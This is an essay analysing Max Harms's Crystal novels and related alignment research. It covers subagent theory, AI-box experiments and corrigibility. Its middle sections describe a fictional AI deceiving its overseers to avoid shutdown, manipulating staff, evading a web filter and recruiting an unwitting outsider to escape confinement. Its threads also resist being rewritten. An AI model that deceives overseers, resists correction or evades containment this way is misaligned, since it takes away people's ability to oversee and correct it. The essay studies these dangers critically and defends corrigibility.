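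Sotala also discusses Internal Family Systems, a kind of therapy that treats a patient's conflicting urges as if they were separate people with good intentions. He tries to show that something like these people could arise from ordinary learning. For example, a robot that has survived a disaster could learn to avoid anything that resembles it, and to react violently if it seems to be happening again. An observer might call these a cautious part and a desperate part, but both could be fairly simple habits. Safety's panic at the sight of two soldiers would fit this description, but Safety is more than a simple habit, since he can also draw up a plan and bribe his sister.

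Sotala had reviewed the first novel on Goodreads three years earlier. The way the siblings use up strength reminded him of some theories of mental fatigue. People can force themselves to do something dull for a while, but it gets harder, and eventually another wish takes over. A currency may be a reasonable way to describe this, even if the brain doesn't literally keep track of one.

Another Goodreads reviewer, Max, wrote in 2019 that the siblings' relationships were fun but perhaps too relatable to be realistic. They are relatable partly because Face is telling the story to humans and likes to imagine her siblings in human form. She pictures Wiki as a bald old man in a toga with a large book on his lap, and Vista as a naked woman. Vista asks why when Face carelessly lets her see the picture.

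Some of the siblings' behaviour is hard to excuse in this way. Dream sulks when he loses an argument, and even Face thinks this is irrational, because finding a mistake ought to help him think better. The June 2021 reviewer also wondered why Wiki dislikes lying, since his goal is to know things, not to tell them to anybody. The first chapter offers a partial answer, when a couple of siblings protest that lying about being one mind will make it harder for the scientists to understand and help them. But Wiki also objects to lies that are unlikely to harm him. He often seems more like a pedantic colleague than a program that wants only knowledge, which makes the book funnier.

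### Should the siblings merge?

Naresh bases his hope that the threads will merge on the human brain. Each half can think, and if a surgeon separates them, he says, each will act by itself and presumably form its own identity. In most people, a thick band of nerves joins the halves, which together feel like one person. He expects the connections between the threads to have the same effect.

The siblings' close connections let them share information but don't give them a shared goal. They come nearest to having one when Gallo is about to switch them off. Their thoughts run together so quickly that Face, looking back through the memory, can't tell who is speaking, and she wonders whether Naresh was closer to being right than he knew. Once the danger passes, Dream and Wiki start arguing again.

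The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that helps to explain what a real merger would involve. Suppose that each sibling gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. Suppose that the group as a whole also chooses in this consistent way. Finally, suppose that whenever all the siblings are indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility, U, must then be a weighted sum of the siblings' utilities:

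U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant

Here u₁ is the first sibling's utility, and w₁ is the weight the group gives it. The group has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, so its score for a gamble can depend only on their scores. Each sibling scores a coin toss between two outcomes halfway between her scores for those outcomes, and the group must do the same. Only a weighted sum of the siblings' scores, plus a constant, always meets both requirements.

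Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be or imply that a group will be consistent. The siblings aren't consistent, because their influence changes from hour to hour as strength moves between them. Dream has almost all the influence after he saves their lives, and much less once he has spent his reward.

This could be expensive once they have money. Suppose Wiki is the strongest sibling on Monday and spends the society's 100 euros on a scientific database. On Tuesday, Face is strongest, so she sells the database for 80 euros and buys a small statue of herself. On Wednesday, Wiki is strongest again and sells the statue for 60. They have lost 40 euros in two days, and either may undo the other's next purchase. Both would have done better by agreeing on Sunday to spend 50 euros each and leave each other's things alone. An agreement like this fixes the weights, and if the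 siblings made one for every decision, they would behave like a single agent.

John Wentworth, an AI researcher, has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined somebody who won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse. No single ranking of the toppings explains this, because somebody who was indifferent would accept a small bribe to swap. The refusals make sense if the person contains two subagents with different tastes, each of which can veto a swap. Nobody can cheat this person through a series of bad trades, because either subagent would veto any trade that left it worse off. Wentworth concluded that a divided mind can still avoid wasting what it has.

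The siblings don't have this protection, because strength doesn't give any of them a veto. Wiki can object to the sale of his database, but Face can outbid him. The Advocate comes closest to having a veto, but she cares only about keeping the siblings alive and awake.

Wentworth changed his emphasis in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. Subagents with vetoes miss opportunities, because each will block a change that leaves it slightly worse off even if the other would gain a great deal. They can do better by agreeing in advance to a rule that sometimes favours one and sometimes the other, using a coin toss if necessary, so that each expects to gain overall. Once they have made enough of these agreements, they act as if they had a single utility function. This works only if the losing subagent cannot back out after the coin toss.

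The siblings may not be able to trust one another this much. They make loans and punish traitors, but they also keep private memories, where they could hide plans like Vista's secret one to delete Body's knowledge of language. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities, and siblings whose private memories give them different information may disagree.

Some of them might also refuse to merge because of what they want. Wiki might be content for a merged mind to know everything, as long as he counted as part of it. But Face wants people to adore her. In Harms's third novel, after the siblings fight over the crystal, she wakes up without the others and is delighted that people are at last paying attention to Face and not to some vague Crystal. Even if a merged mind became the most popular being in history, Face might feel that the adoration was going to someone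 else.

If the siblings could make unbreakable agreements, most of them would be better off merging their goals. They could keep their separate skills, since one agent can use different parts of itself to see and to remember. Without such agreements, each is right to stay separate and keep some strength in reserve. A sibling who merged first and trusted the others to be fair would be taking the same risk Sacrifice took.

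The scientists have less to gain from a merger than Naresh thinks. Sacrifice is already dead, so none of the remaining siblings would want the new mind to value obedience at all. Face has her own reasons to stop Wiki from killing a child, although she might be asleep or out of strength when it mattered. A merger could make her concern for people permanent, but what concerns her is how much they adore her.

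### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can test whether a language model's choices fit together as if it had one set of preferences, even though nobody builds one by writing goal threads and giving them a currency. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed models two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome they preferred. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order, in case a model was choosing whichever came first. Then they looked for a set of utilities, one number for each outcome, that would predict the answers.

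Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it prefers a holiday to a car, a car to a piano and a piano to a holiday. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups of three options they checked formed a circle like this. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models without anyone designing them, and that developers may need to change these values directly as well as correcting the models' behaviour. Some of the values were unpleasant. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices implying that people's lives were worth more in some countries than in others.

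Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed this kind of finding in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They asked models about their values in several formats and found that small changes in the question could greatly change the answers. When they re-examined GPT-4o's choices between lives in different countries and allowed "no preference" as an answer, most of the apparent ranking disappeared.

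Their criticism is strongest against the claims about particular values. Somebody who thinks all lives are equal but has to choose between them may fall back on a slight habit, and if the researcher asks often enough, the habit will look like a conviction. The finding that more capable models are more consistent is harder to explain away. Random answers wouldn't produce so few circular preferences among hundreds of outcomes, and a habit of choosing the first option would show up when the researchers swapped the order. The larger models probably do have fairly stable tendencies when they answer this kind of question, but those tendencies may not survive a change in wording and may have little to do with what the models would do as agents.

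Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model had only one goal, because by Harsanyi's theorem a group of siblings who had settled on fixed weights for their goals would be just as consistent. Inconsistent answers wouldn't show that the model was divided, since a single confused mind could also give them.

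## How does the AI deceive the researchers who confine it?

The scientists in Rome have to judge whether Socrates has one mind or several, with little evidence except what he says and does. The laboratory's restrictions are supposed to stop him from leaving the building or contacting anybody outside it, which would reduce the harm if the scientists judged wrongly.

### What keeps the robot in

Harms explains the purpose of some of these measures and leaves readers to infer the rest.

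| Restriction | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Socrates may not walk about without permission | The robot running away or doing damage |
| The staff lock Body up every night and turn off its sensors | The robot acting while nobody is there to watch |
| The siblings can read the web but can't send anything, except search terms to a few approved sites | The AI contacting people or doing things the scientists can't supervise |
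| A filter is supposed to screen web searches | The AI finding unsuitable material |
| An ethics supervisor can press for disconnection | The scientists' fondness for the machine keeping a dangerous AI switched on |
| The scientists install an obedient thread and test for any wish to survive | The AI refusing orders or resisting a shutdown |
| American soldiers guard the project | Terrorists attacking the laboratory |

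The staff confine the robot's body better than its mind. They quickly stopped an earlier escape attempt, but they leave the web connected at night, so the siblings have at least eight hours to read and plan without anyone talking to them.

The web connection is a compromise, because the scientists want the machine to learn. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Face calls the web "a book that never ran out of pages".

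The scientists also talk too freely in front of the robot. Face has been studying pornography to learn how human bodies work, and on her first evening she asks Marco such a blunt sexual question that he shouts. He then wonders aloud why the team's filter didn't block the pornography. Enzo Rana, who runs the web connection, takes him aside to discuss it. The siblings conclude that Rana is hiding something, and Face starts to wonder what else she can't see.

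### Why the siblings fear being rewritten

The scientists think of rewriting a thread as maintenance. When the robot, Socrates, asks Naresh if he is going to kill one of the threads, Naresh asks whether Socrates believes that a deleted thread dies. The siblings say that it does, because death is the destruction of any process that is intelligent and self-aware enough. Naresh interrupts to protest that the old Vista was only a subprogram and that only people can die. He says that Socrates as a whole could perhaps die, but that replacing one part doesn't kill him.

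The old Vista begged and fought when the scientists took her away, although she knew they would install a modified version in the morning. She wanted to see the universe herself, so somebody else seeing it was no use to her.

Vista's goal gave her a more personal reason to resist being replaced than a program that only wanted the universe to be seen would have had. Such a program might have resisted less, as long as it trusted its replacement to want the same thing. The other siblings didn't try to save Vista because they expected a new Vista to do her job. They agree with Naresh that a thread is replaceable, but each makes an exception for itself.

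Face later wonders whether a human would accept a moderate sum of money for an operation to remove sexual desire. She can't answer, but many people would probably refuse. They could feel that they were losing part of themselves without thinking of the desire as a separate person.

The siblings also know how the scientists caught the earlier threads, because the scientists left those threads' memories in Body, where the siblings can read them.

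Harms's interview with 80,000 Hours opens with a warning that nobody can start over after an AI has killed everyone. The scientists in the novel still can, and they have done so twice. But each time, they leave the next group of threads a record of what the last group did wrong.

### The conversation that saves the siblings

Before the crisis in the first chapter, the robot calls itself "we" in almost every sentence. This is accurate, because it has several minds, but Naresh takes it for a quirk of grammar. The siblings do lie about smaller things. When Socrates admits that he hasn't heard Naresh for fourteen minutes, he blames internal diagnostics and doesn't mention Vista's interest in Naresh's trousers.

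Naresh begins to understand Socrates's "we" only when the robot asks about killing and then insists that "I" and "we" are different. He mutters that Socrates is deeply pathological. When Socrates asks what this means, Naresh explains that the threads should have merged into one self, which tells the siblings what he would expect to hear from a healthy machine.

Gallo comes in with three muscular students, who stand around Body. She and Naresh soon agree, in front of the robot, to disconnect it. The siblings are frantic, but Socrates, in his usual flat voice, asks the scientists to wait. He says he wants to stop being pathological and thinks he can repair the problem himself. The siblings actually want to stay alive, and they have agreed to say nothing that hints at this.

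The siblings even plan when to change pronouns. Socrates keeps saying "we" until the repair is supposedly finished, then switches to "I", so that the change will look like a result of the repair. One sibling points out that Naresh will run more tests. Another replies that changing their grammar won't make those tests any harder to pass, and that they can worry about them once they are out of danger.

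Gallo finds the quick repair very convenient and asks how Socrates did it. The siblings have no idea how such a repair would work, so Socrates gives a modest-sounding answer. He truthfully tells her that he doesn't understand his design as well as she does, and adds that he has no words for what he feels inside his mind.

Naresh then tries to help by suggesting a metaphor. This helps the siblings because nobody can check a metaphor, and they couldn't have invented a technical explanation that would satisfy two experts. Dream uses nearly all his strength to have Socrates call metaphor the sharpest blade in the armoury of language, though one without a handle. Naresh is delighted and wonders whether Socrates found the phrase on the web, but Gallo tells them to get back to the point.

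Dream's story about dogs and their handlers explains nothing, as Face notices, but Dream uses it to tell Naresh that his theory has come true. Dream still has to satisfy Gallo, who has argued that a machine with no wish to survive wouldn't ask about death. Socrates now argues that asking such an alarming question shows he wasn't protecting himself, and says he was merely curious.

Gallo is right, because Growth asked out of fear. But he protected himself so badly that his question also fits Dream's explanation. To tell which explanation is true, Gallo would have to know how well the machine could predict her reaction, and at this point the siblings hardly understand people.

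Gallo gives in without really believing Socrates. She sees that Naresh won't let her switch off the machine, she admits that this looks like a false alarm, and she is late for other work. Naresh argued that they could run diagnostics after the repair, but she leaves without running any.

Face wonders afterwards whether these scientists are unusually stupid or all humans are this careless. She is a little unfair, because Naresh can't read the siblings' memories as she can. But he told Socrates what result he hoped for, suggested a description of it that nobody could test, and then accepted that description.

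The lie causes trouble that evening, when Gallo asks for a status report and Socrates says that all six of his goal threads are working. She asks why there are six. The siblings have to explain that the repair added a thread for unity, which convinces her that the machine is now writing its own goals. Slovinsky thinks this is a sign of health, and the two argue about it without questioning whether the new thread exists.

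### A different Socrates for each person

Face doesn't help in the first crisis, but she soon takes over most of the deception. She learns what each person fears or likes and chooses the robot's words accordingly.

Face treats Gallo especially unkindly on that first evening. After Gallo warns the room that the machine might kill a child, Angelo Vigleone, one of the directors, tells her to let the robot speak. Face has Socrates thank him by his title so that everyone will see the director as the robot's ally. Socrates later says that Gallo knows how much he cares about people, then asks whether she is being emotional and what he can do to help her.

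By then Gallo has left the room and can't reply. Yan kindly tells Socrates not to worry, because humans are good at looking after one another. Gallo gave a serious warning about the machine, but her colleagues are now discussing her state of mind.

Face does more research on Zephyr, the American captain, and finds some pages that Zephyr wrote as a teenager. Vista works out Zephyr's rank from her uniform. When Bolyai complains about the "American Empire", Face sees Zephyr frown for half a second. Face interrupts Vigleone to explain why the soldiers are needed, and ends with the remark about relief that alarmed Safety.

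Face is betting that the soldiers will hear a frightened person who needs protection, and Zephyr's smile suggests that they do. Vigleone is annoyed at the interruption, so Face plans to apologise to him in private.

In another of the original passages on Goodreads, Socrates tells Myrodyn, who replaces Gallo as head of ethics, what he would do if his work as a baker put humans out of a job. He would share his methods with them, write to governments on their behalf, and support those too old to find new work. Myrodyn smiles and then covers his mouth, and Face suspects that he didn't mean to show his pleasure. The answer is excellent, but Myrodyn can't tell from it whether any part of the machine cares about bakers.

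Face also learns to use humour, though she finds nothing funny. She thinks laughter evolved partly to tell other people that there is no danger. If she is right, making her guards laugh is a good way to stop them worrying about her.

### How the siblings reach the outside world

The escape begins because Face wants to read about Gallo. Naresh mentions that Gallo uses a social network, forgetting that Socrates would need an account to see her page. Face can't open an account without an email address. She has only a few seconds left of the time she bought from her siblings, so she interrupts Naresh and asks him what to do. He tells Socrates to forget about email, the network and Gallo. When Socrates starts to ask why, Naresh makes it an order.

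Naresh has now seen that the machine badly wants something outside the laboratory. He seems to think his order settles the matter, as it might if the obedient thread were still alive. Face goes straight to her siblings. Wiki knows about the restriction but has never taken much interest in it. Dream loves the problem and works on it for more than three days before announcing, in the middle of the night, that he has found a gap in the filter.

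The gap lets the siblings send a few words at a time to strangers who run websites. They plan to hire one of them to help the siblings get full access to the internet. Safety fears that the scientists are monitoring what the siblings do online, so they decide to write in African languages that nobody in the laboratory is likely to read. Face starts learning Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba.

The others pay her to write the messages, which is difficult with so few words. If she begs, the stranger may report her to a government. If she offers too much money, he will think it's a fraud. If she admits to being a machine, he may be frightened, but if she pretends to be human, he will wonder why she writes so strangely.

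They begin at eleven at night, an hour later than they would have if Safety were less nervous, and continue until the staff are due back. Their method is slow and produces so much unusual traffic that many websites' automatic defences shut them out. By morning they have sent sixteen complete messages. The scientists carry on as usual, and Face spends the day checking for replies about every thirty seconds.

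Just after 2 a.m. on the second night, a programmer who seems to live in or near Tanzania replies. He apologises for his poor Swahili and asks about the prize money. The siblings look him up and find that he is 23. Face decides that he wants fame, sex and money, probably in that order.

The message he received was supposedly from a web company looking for an engineer. He doesn't know that anyone is trying to confine an AI, so he has no reason to ask whether he should help it. The siblings eventually get past the filter, as David Thomas recounts in his 2020 Goodreads review, and Face is soon running dozens of dating profiles.

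### Why readers take the AI's side

Because Face tells the story, readers know about the deception from the start, including who is lying, which sibling objected and what everyone is afraid of. If Naresh told it, he would probably describe a promising student who turned out to have been deceiving him all along. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2024, particularly liked the difference between how Body behaves and what goes on inside it.

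Some readers still side with the AI despite its deceptions. Thomas wrote that he ended up rooting for it and felt bad about its setbacks, even though some of its actions were cold and calculating. Another Goodreads reviewer, Grace, enjoyed the tension of wondering whether the scientists would find out and destroy the siblings "out of fear". The siblings would describe the motive the same way, but Gallo would say that she had good reasons, and she would be right about many of them.

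Someone who read the book twice wrote on the fan site A Very Literary Wiki that it needed much more of the siblings outsmarting intelligent humans and trying to get out of their box. That wish is understandable because the siblings are in danger from the first chapter, and readers follow each narrow escape from inside their shared mind. Face, the narrator, also has little interest in being fair to Gallo, whose warnings come across mostly as shouting that threatens Face.

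Readers should be as wary of Face as Naresh ought to have been. She admits that she lied to the scientists, but she is telling the story to humans, and her Purpose is to make humans adore her. In the prologue she begs her readers to believe her and says she wants them to know her. Readers who finish the opening chapters hoping that Gallo will fail have come to like a dangerous machine after listening to it for several hours.

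In a 2017 Goodreads review, Zachary Jacobi recommended the first half of the book as a tract about how hard an AI might be to contain. Readers who sympathise with Face may understand this difficulty better, because they can feel how hard it would be to switch her off.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. Some people had suggested keeping a new AI on sealed hardware, where it could only talk to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought an AI much cleverer than humans would persuade its programmers to release it. Others couldn't imagine being persuaded, so he offered to play the AI himself.

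In the rules of *The AI-Box Experiment*, one player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may reject any argument, for good or bad reasons. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or favours. The AI player also can't win by a trick, because the gatekeeper must knowingly choose to let the AI out.

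Yudkowsky won both of the games he played in 2002. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he reported that he had since played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the losers or whether it would work on a trained guard. Five games are also too few to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in. Still, some people who were sure they would refuse gave in, even though a human was playing the AI.

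The siblings don't need to persuade the scientists to release them, only to leave them switched on and trust them. They have weeks of daily contact with several gatekeepers and can exploit the quarrels between them. The siblings can also divide the work, so Vista can watch a scientist's expression while Dream invents an excuse and Face decides how it should sound. To reach the outside world, they combine a gap in a filter with a false job offer to a man who doesn't know he is helping a confined AI.

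Yudkowsky's rules describe a similar case, in which a gatekeeper gives the AI an internet connection meant only for reading. Yudkowsky considered this an obvious way for a real AI to escape, but it wouldn't count as a win in the game because the gatekeeper wouldn't have decided to release the AI.

The siblings are also much less clever than the AI Yudkowsky had in mind. They can't follow Naresh's mathematics, and they lose most of their early games of chess. If machines like these can get out, the scientists need to worry about confinement long before they build something that can outthink them. But because this box has a flaw, the escape is weaker evidence about whether a well-built one would hold.

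Harms may have had the experiment in mind, since he belonged to the community in which it was famous and the escape in his novel uses a weakness that the experiment's rules describe. But neither his preface nor his biographical note mentions it. When explaining the trilogy's origins, he has discussed a different argument, about whether a single AI would take over the world. The novel takes up the same question as the experiment, but it may not be a reply to it.

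### Are the researchers too careless to believe?

Kaj Sotala liked the first half of the novel very much, but he had one complaint about it in his January 2016 Goodreads review. He thought the siblings' way of contacting the outside world was so visible that the scientists should have caught it, and that in this one case they were "acting like idiots just for the sake of the plot". He didn't find the method itself implausible.

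Other readers disagreed about the escape. One wrote on Goodreads in June 2021 that it was well done. Another, Chris, complained in 2024 that Harms had spent scores of pages on web technology without keeping the details consistent, when he could have just said that the siblings hacked the firewall. That shorter version would have hidden the problem that bothered Sotala.

Harms gives the scientists some excuses. They have caught earlier deceptions by watching what the robot did, but this time it sits motionless in a locked room. They believe it is obedient and has no wish to survive, so they have little reason to suspect a plot. Gallo, the person most likely to suspect one, is away from the laboratory on private matters when Dream starts work.

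Real developers leave gaps too. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a model exploiting a misconfigured test environment. This makes it more believable that the scientists would leave a gap in their filter, but Sotala complained that they didn't notice the siblings using it.

He is right about that. Writing in Swahili might stop the scientists from understanding the messages, but it doesn't hide the fact that a machine that is only supposed to be reading has been frantically active for hours. The automatic defences of ordinary websites detect that something is wrong, yet the laboratory apparently has no similar alarm, even though its scientists fear for all life on Earth. Harms could have solved this with a short scene in which Rana sees the traffic and blames a faulty program. The scientists would still have made a serious mistake, but a more believable one.

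## What becomes of the AI after it leaves the laboratory?

In Rome, the scientists could switch the robot off, and all the siblings urgently needed to prevent that. Once the robot is free, this threat is weaker, which also weakens the siblings' main reason to cooperate.

### Zephyr and the Águilas

The society holds together at first. Kaj Sotala noted in his Goodreads review that the second half of the first novel shifts from the siblings' internal politics to the plans the AI as a whole makes to reach its goals.

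The robot, now called Crystal Socrates or just Crystal, spends much of this time with Zephyr, the American captain who called it a "person" in Rome, and with a group called the Águilas. robotowilliam, a reader who went through the book twice, describes most of the group as "alternative emo type people" and complains about their abbreviated English and how much Crystal and Zephyr talk.

Face considers talking to Zephyr a good use of time. A passage from the second novel, quoted on Goodreads, follows Nate, a soldier who has rejected the army but is still loyal to Zephyr. She has taught him about the evils of the American empire and the need for a new society like the one on Mars. In Rome, Zephyr had frowned at the words "American Empire", and Face had hurried to defend the soldiers. Either Zephyr has changed her mind since then or Face misread her.

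Nate reasons that if Captain Zephyr trusts the robot, he should too. Naresh at least ran tests, but Nate hasn't examined the machine himself, and presumably neither have other soldiers who think as he does. Face needs to win over only one admired person to gain that person's followers, but Face could lose them all at once if Zephyr changed her mind. In a 2018 Goodreads review of *Crystal Mentality*, Hadas Sloin found Zephyr's many crises of faith in Crystal repetitive.

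Daniel Grey's 2016 Goodreads review mentions sex between the robot and a woman. Face might well come to treat sex as another way to be adored. A lover who took Crystal for a single person would be mistaken, since Face is only one of the rival goals in Crystal's mind.

### The nameless

The aliens, whom the novels call the nameless, become prominent near the end of the first book. Humans know them mainly through their ship's broadcasts about perverts, and nobody on Earth can be sure that "pervert" is a good translation of what the nameless mean.

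Goodreads quotes an outburst from the first novel, without naming the speaker, that closely resembles the style of these broadcasts. The speaker declares that "All people know that Earth is poisoned with perverts and evil things", then expresses disgust at fish and warns of "fish-perversion". The speaker is probably one of the nameless, and if so, their revulsion extends well beyond human behavior.

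The strangest words in the outburst may be "all people know". The speaker states that fish are disgusting without arguing for it, and seems not to have considered that a listener might disagree. Face could never make this mistake. To win people's adoration she has to know what each of them believes and wants, so she spends her first days learning how Naresh, Gallo and Zephyr differ.

Face has inhuman goals, but humans can follow her thinking. She learned about the world from the human web, and she explains herself to human readers in terms they know. If Gallo could have read the siblings' private conversations, she would have understood the danger within minutes, but a transcript of the nameless might not have helped her at all. The nameless raise a difficulty separate from orthogonality, which is about what a mind wants. A mind may divide up the world so differently that people can't tell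 what it wants, even when it broadcasts its opinions to the whole planet.

Readers disagree about how well Harms portrays the aliens, called the nameless. Sotala called them "genuinely alien", and Sloin thought the portrayal brilliant but wasn't sure what they had to do with the robot's story. Anna, who reviewed *Crystal Mentality* in 2019, admired the attempt to show something profoundly different from anything we know but found the result one-dimensional. Her objection has some force, since the species is known mostly for being disgusted. Harms tries to address this in the second novel with a chapter from the aliens' point of view, which another reader, Maja, thought might be the weirdest in the book.

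The first novel ends without explaining how the aliens are connected with the crystal in the robot's chest. Tony, who reviewed the sequel in 2017, says it explains where the crystal came from.

### The flight to Mars

By the start of *Crystal Mentality*, Face has hijacked an alien ship and is heading for Mars to get away from the humans whose love she wants. The people living there left Earth to escape what they saw as its high-tech decadence. They consider the robot soulless and did not invite it.

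The Martians are a much harder audience for Face than the scientists in Rome, who wanted Socrates to succeed and only needed encouragement. The Martians object to the kind of thing she is, so good manners won't be enough. She also can't give them her full attention, because by now her siblings are fighting her for control of Body.

In a passage from this book quoted on Goodreads, Face assesses her chances. Her strongest rivals are Growth and a sibling called Vision, a name none of them used in the laboratory. She thinks both are better than she is. They spent thousands of hours thinking about engineering while she was learning about people, and she now decides that people, though valuable, are nothing next to the power and precision of custom machinery.

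Face still wants to be adored, but she has started to value humans for what they can do for her in a war, and they do badly by that measure.

Her complaint also shows what went wrong with the siblings' economy. By Ricardo's argument, they should all have gained by specialising, but progress in some specialities makes further progress easier. A sibling who designs better machines can use them to design still better ones, while charming Naresh has no such compounding effect.

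An invented example shows how quickly a difference in self-improvement matters. Suppose Growth and Face both start with 100 units of ability. Growth puts everything into improving himself and gains 10 per cent a day, while Face spends most of her effort on humans and gains 2 per cent. After thirty days, without either of them cheating, Growth has about 1,745 units and Face has 181, which makes Growth almost ten times as capable.

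Strength can't easily correct this, because it settles only arguments about Body, and Body is no longer the only thing worth controlling. A sibling who can build his own machines can win the war even if he loses every argument about Body.

Face could save herself by imitating Growth, but she would then have to neglect people, at least until she was safe. The other siblings are in the same position. Whatever its final goal, a sibling that doesn't spend its time on engineering and defence is likely to lose to one that does. A Spanish-speaking reviewer of *Crystal Mentality* noticed this in 2017 and connected it with Steve Omohundro, who is known for his work on instrumental convergence. The siblings' shared needs kept them cooperating in Rome but now make them rivals.

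It may also explain why some readers missed the earlier Face. Sloin thought Crystal had become much less human, which she considered logical for an AI but less compelling to read about. Another reviewer, William, was relieved that Face's interests had moved away from Zephyr.

### Why Wiki doesn't see it coming

Face is most scornful of Wiki. Wiki still thinks of the siblings as allies, and he never considers growing beyond his limits because he regards that as Growth's job. She says he hasn't even worked out that their goals are "perpendicular".

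She is right to call the goals perpendicular. A gain for one isn't inherently a loss for the other, as it would be if they were opposed, so in principle Wiki could know everything while everybody adores Face. Wiki and Face come into conflict only because both need the same machines. Wiki is right that none of his siblings objects to knowledge, but he wrongly concludes that he is safe.

By this point, trust survives in the society mainly in Wiki, who hasn't noticed that it has become dangerous. Face wonders whether she can use his innocence against Growth and Vision. If she explained the situation to him, she would gain an ally who understood what he was fighting for, and two weaker siblings might together hold off a stronger one. But he would then also understand Face, and would want guarantees she can't give. She is better off for now if he goes on trusting her.

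Readers see less of the scheming than they did while the AI was in Rome. In a 2019 review, Timothy compared the first book to a heist film in which the audience is in on the plan, and complained that in *Crystal Mentality* he learned of things after they had happened. He attributed this to the leaps in technology. Learning of events late also suits a story narrated by Face, a sibling who is falling behind, because Growth has no reason to tell Face what he is building.

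### When a goal stops making sense

Tony's review praises the second book most for its narrator's intelligence explosion and ontological crisis. In an intelligence explosion, an AI makes itself better at improving itself, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. In an ontological crisis, a mind learns so much about the world that the terms defining its goal no longer fit what it knows.

Several words in Face's Purpose could become ambiguous in this way. She wants humans to know and adore her. Suppose she learns to copy a person's mind and run the copy on a computer. When her siblings wrote her goal, they didn't specify whether such a copy counts as a human. If it does, a thousand copies of one devoted admirer might count as a thousand admirers, and she could make them far more easily than she could win over a hostile town on Mars. If it doesn't, she needs to say what the copy lacks.

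The others have the same problem. Vista wants to perceive the universe, but someone could offer her a detailed false one. Safety wants to survive, but he would have to decide whether a backup of him is Safety or someone else with his memories. The old Vista had already answered a similar question by fighting against being replaced.

More intelligence doesn't settle what Face's Purpose means. A cleverer Face will see more ways to read it, but she can only choose between them using the values she already has, and the meaning of those values is in doubt. An engineer who had tested her thoroughly in Rome would have learned how she treated the humans she met there, but not what she would later count as a human.

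The prologue to the first novel hints at what she decides. She badly wants its readers to know her, even though she believes they live in a false world, so she evidently thinks people in an artificial world still count.

### The last siblings

Bria, who reviewed *Crystal Mentality* soon after it came out, liked how it treats human folly as something Face must deal with to fulfil her Purpose. In 2018, Cameron McAvoy called it a rare story that could make readers root for the villain and "cheer the death of the heroine". If the heroine is Face, her death isn't permanent, because she is awake and talking in *Crystal Eternity*.

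In that book the siblings fight over their base and the crystal, and whoever controls the crystal can now decide which of the others goes on thinking. Gallo had this power in the laboratory, and the siblings once joined forces to keep her from using it. None of the bargains they made in Rome could hold once this was at stake. If a sibling promised to share the crystal, the rest would have to trust it never to change its mind, and they have all seen what happened to Sacrifice.

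Face wakes up afterwards without the others, delighted to have people's attention to herself.

The prologue again shows most plainly where this leads for humanity, because by then Face and the sister who built the false world are both gods. Harms wanted to know what would happen with several AIs, and his answer seems to be that starting with several isn't much protection. The society in Rome had half a dozen members who kept one another in check, but by the end enormous power belongs to very few.

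People's prospects then depend on what those few want. Face needs humans to exist, because only their adoration will satisfy her, and this is more than most of her siblings could offer. But she doesn't necessarily need them to be free, or to have any say in whether they adore her. Her description of her sister's world as a prison is also somewhat suspect, because her sister is a rival who has people whose attention Face wants.

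Reviewers of the second book disagreed about how to view Face. William wrote of the "plight of Face", while another reader enjoyed the book but called her "a homicidal computer". A third, writing in January 2025, read the story as a warning about real laboratories and insisted that "This thing isn't Human", however human it seems.

Harms suggests testing a frightening story by changing its details and seeing whether the danger goes away. The obvious detail to change here is which of the mind's rival goals wins. If Growth won, humans would be useful to him only until he could build something better. Wiki would study them, no matter how much it harmed them. Safety would see all eight billion of them as possible threats.

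## How does the author's later research answer the problem the novels pose?

It would matter less which sibling won the war if people could change the winner's goal afterwards. But a mind that wants only adoration or knowledge has a strong reason to stop anyone who tries to make it want something else. In 2024 Harms proposed a goal that wouldn't give an AI this reason to resist. Under his plan, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), the AI would care only about keeping certain people able to correct it.

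### What Harms means by "corrigible"

Harms borrows the word "principal" from economics, where it means the person or group an agent works for. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent is corrigible if its principal stays in charge even when the agent becomes far more powerful. The principal must know what is happening and be able to step in and fix the agent's mistakes. In a November 2025 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates*, Harms said the closest human example was a good personal assistant, who leaves the important decisions to the boss and mentions facts the boss may have missed.

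A corrigible AI does more than obey. Suppose its principal orders it to shut down, not knowing that a spy is waiting in the server room to tamper with it. The AI warns the principal about the spy and then shuts down, whereas a merely obedient AI would just shut down.

Corrigibility also takes more than being too weak to resist change. Harms pointed out to Shapira that engineers could change GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, whenever they liked, but only because it couldn't stop them. The siblings are in the same position in Rome, where the scientists have already wiped out two groups of them.

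### Why the AI should want nothing else

Around 2014, MIRI's researchers tried to solve the smaller problem of building an AI that would do a job, such as making paperclips, and still let people switch it off. The job gives the AI a reason to stop people from switching it off. The researchers tried adjusting its goal so that it would expect to score equally well whether it was switched off or not. Harms told Shapira that this fails when the AI builds a successor, because nothing in its goal makes it build one that is also indifferent to being switched off.

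Harms thinks the mistake was to start with a paperclip maker and try to add safety to it. An AI that wants only to keep its principal in control has no other goal to protect. It also has a reason to make its successor corrigible, since the principal could otherwise lose control to the successor.

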